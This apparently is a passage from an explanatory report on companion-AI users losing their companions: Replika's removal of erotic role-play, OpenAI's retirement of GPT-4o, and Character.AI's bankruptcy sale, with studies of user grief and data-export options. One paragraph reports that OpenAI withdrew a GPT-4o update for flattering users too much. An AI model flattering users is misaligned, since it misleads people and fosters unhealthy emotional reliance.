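| Replika removed erotic role-play, February 2023 | The app and the companion, which now refused sexual conversation | The earlier version, from 24 March, if they had joined before 1 February |
| OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | Conversations, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT, all continued by newer models | Nothing within ChatGPT, though OpenAI still sold access to developers |
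| Character.AI went bankrupt and found a buyer, October to December 2026 | The working service; adults' accounts, characters and chats will transfer if the sale closes | Not yet relevant for adults; accounts of under-18s will not transfer |

On 3 February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika, which sells a companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. The company faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its yearly revenue. It strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions then answered sexual messages with lines such as "let's change the subject". Saved conversations would not have helped users restore the old behaviour, because the new limits would still have applied.

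De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums before and after that date. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. The share of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, which is 63 posts after the change. The researchers found no similar rise in negative posts during the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update. That makes their comparison stronger than the one for GPT-5, although people in distress are probably more likely to post.

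A later experiment with 320 users of companion apps tested whether the option to restore an old version would help. Some users imagined an update that made their companion cold. Those who could not restore the old version rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 39 for those who could. People whose companion had not changed scored 8, or 16 if the company offered to restore an earlier version anyway. The offer may have made them wonder what was different.

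In another experiment, an update that only improved the companion's command of language made people more likely to feel that it was no longer the same companion. The scores were 46 out of 100 with the improvement and 18 without it. All of these people were imagining an update, so real reactions could be stronger or weaker. Still, the result suggests why a provider can sincerely call a new model better while a user feels they have lost their companion.

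OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people use. That percentage covers all ChatGPT users, although OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying ones. OpenAI also argued that users' complaints had led it to improve the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that people could now adjust warmth and enthusiasm themselves. It retired GPT-5.1 less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

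Safety was part of the dispute from the start. Wu records that OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. The warmth people wanted to keep was therefore close to what the company considered a fault. Just before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users objected partly to the new model's colder personality.

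*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint across several GPT models and found that their empathy had not changed. Users may still have noticed a real difference, because a model can respond to distress with as much empathy as before but lose the humour and spontaneity that participants in *Large Language Lovers* said they missed.

Many objections were about choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," wrote one user in Lai's collection. Only 31 posts used strong words like "forced" or "imposed", and 52% of them also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that described little or no loss of choice. In Wu's larger collection of 61,846 posts, 37% of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29% mentioned users' rights, and 28% said nothing else was an equal replacement. A language model sorted these posts.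 Because their writers had chosen a protest hashtag, the percentages describe the protest and not ChatGPT's users in general.

OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* explains that ChatGPT users on most personal plans can download a file with their chat history. The file contains the text of the conversations but not the model that wrote the replies. Developers could still pay for GPT-4o after February, but Wu notes that OpenAI soon withdrew the version it had kept in line with ChatGPT. The newest remaining version dated from November 2024, so even someone with the skill to use it would have been talking to an earlier GPT-4o than the one they had lost.

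The change at Character.AI began with the company's finances. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) announced the bankruptcy on 12 October and blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) describes lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using the service. The company warned that it would shut down the platform if it received no suitable offer. Begeek's *Character.AI au bord du gouffre* (2026) advised users to save their data quickly, and a privacy guide from DeleteMe describes an export option in the account settings.

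On 2 December the company named a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had bid more than $32 million for the platform, including its AI models. A court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month. Adults should then be able to open their old characters and chats as before. The buyer will own the models, so the characters need not change at first. The company has promised continued access to the characters, but it has not promised that they will run on the same models.

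The transfer that preserves a character also gives a new owner users' private conversations. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale because of children's privacy. By their count, 2.1 million of more than 21 million American accounts belonged to minors. The company has since said that the deal excludes accounts of users under 18. Those users will lose the characters they made unless they can save a copy first, though the loss may protect some of them, even if they did not ask for that protection.

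One participant in *Large Language Lovers* moved her companion to a model running on her own computer, where nobody else can retire the model or change its instructions. She could not run GPT-4o there because OpenAI had never released its parameters, so she had to switch to a different model to make the move.
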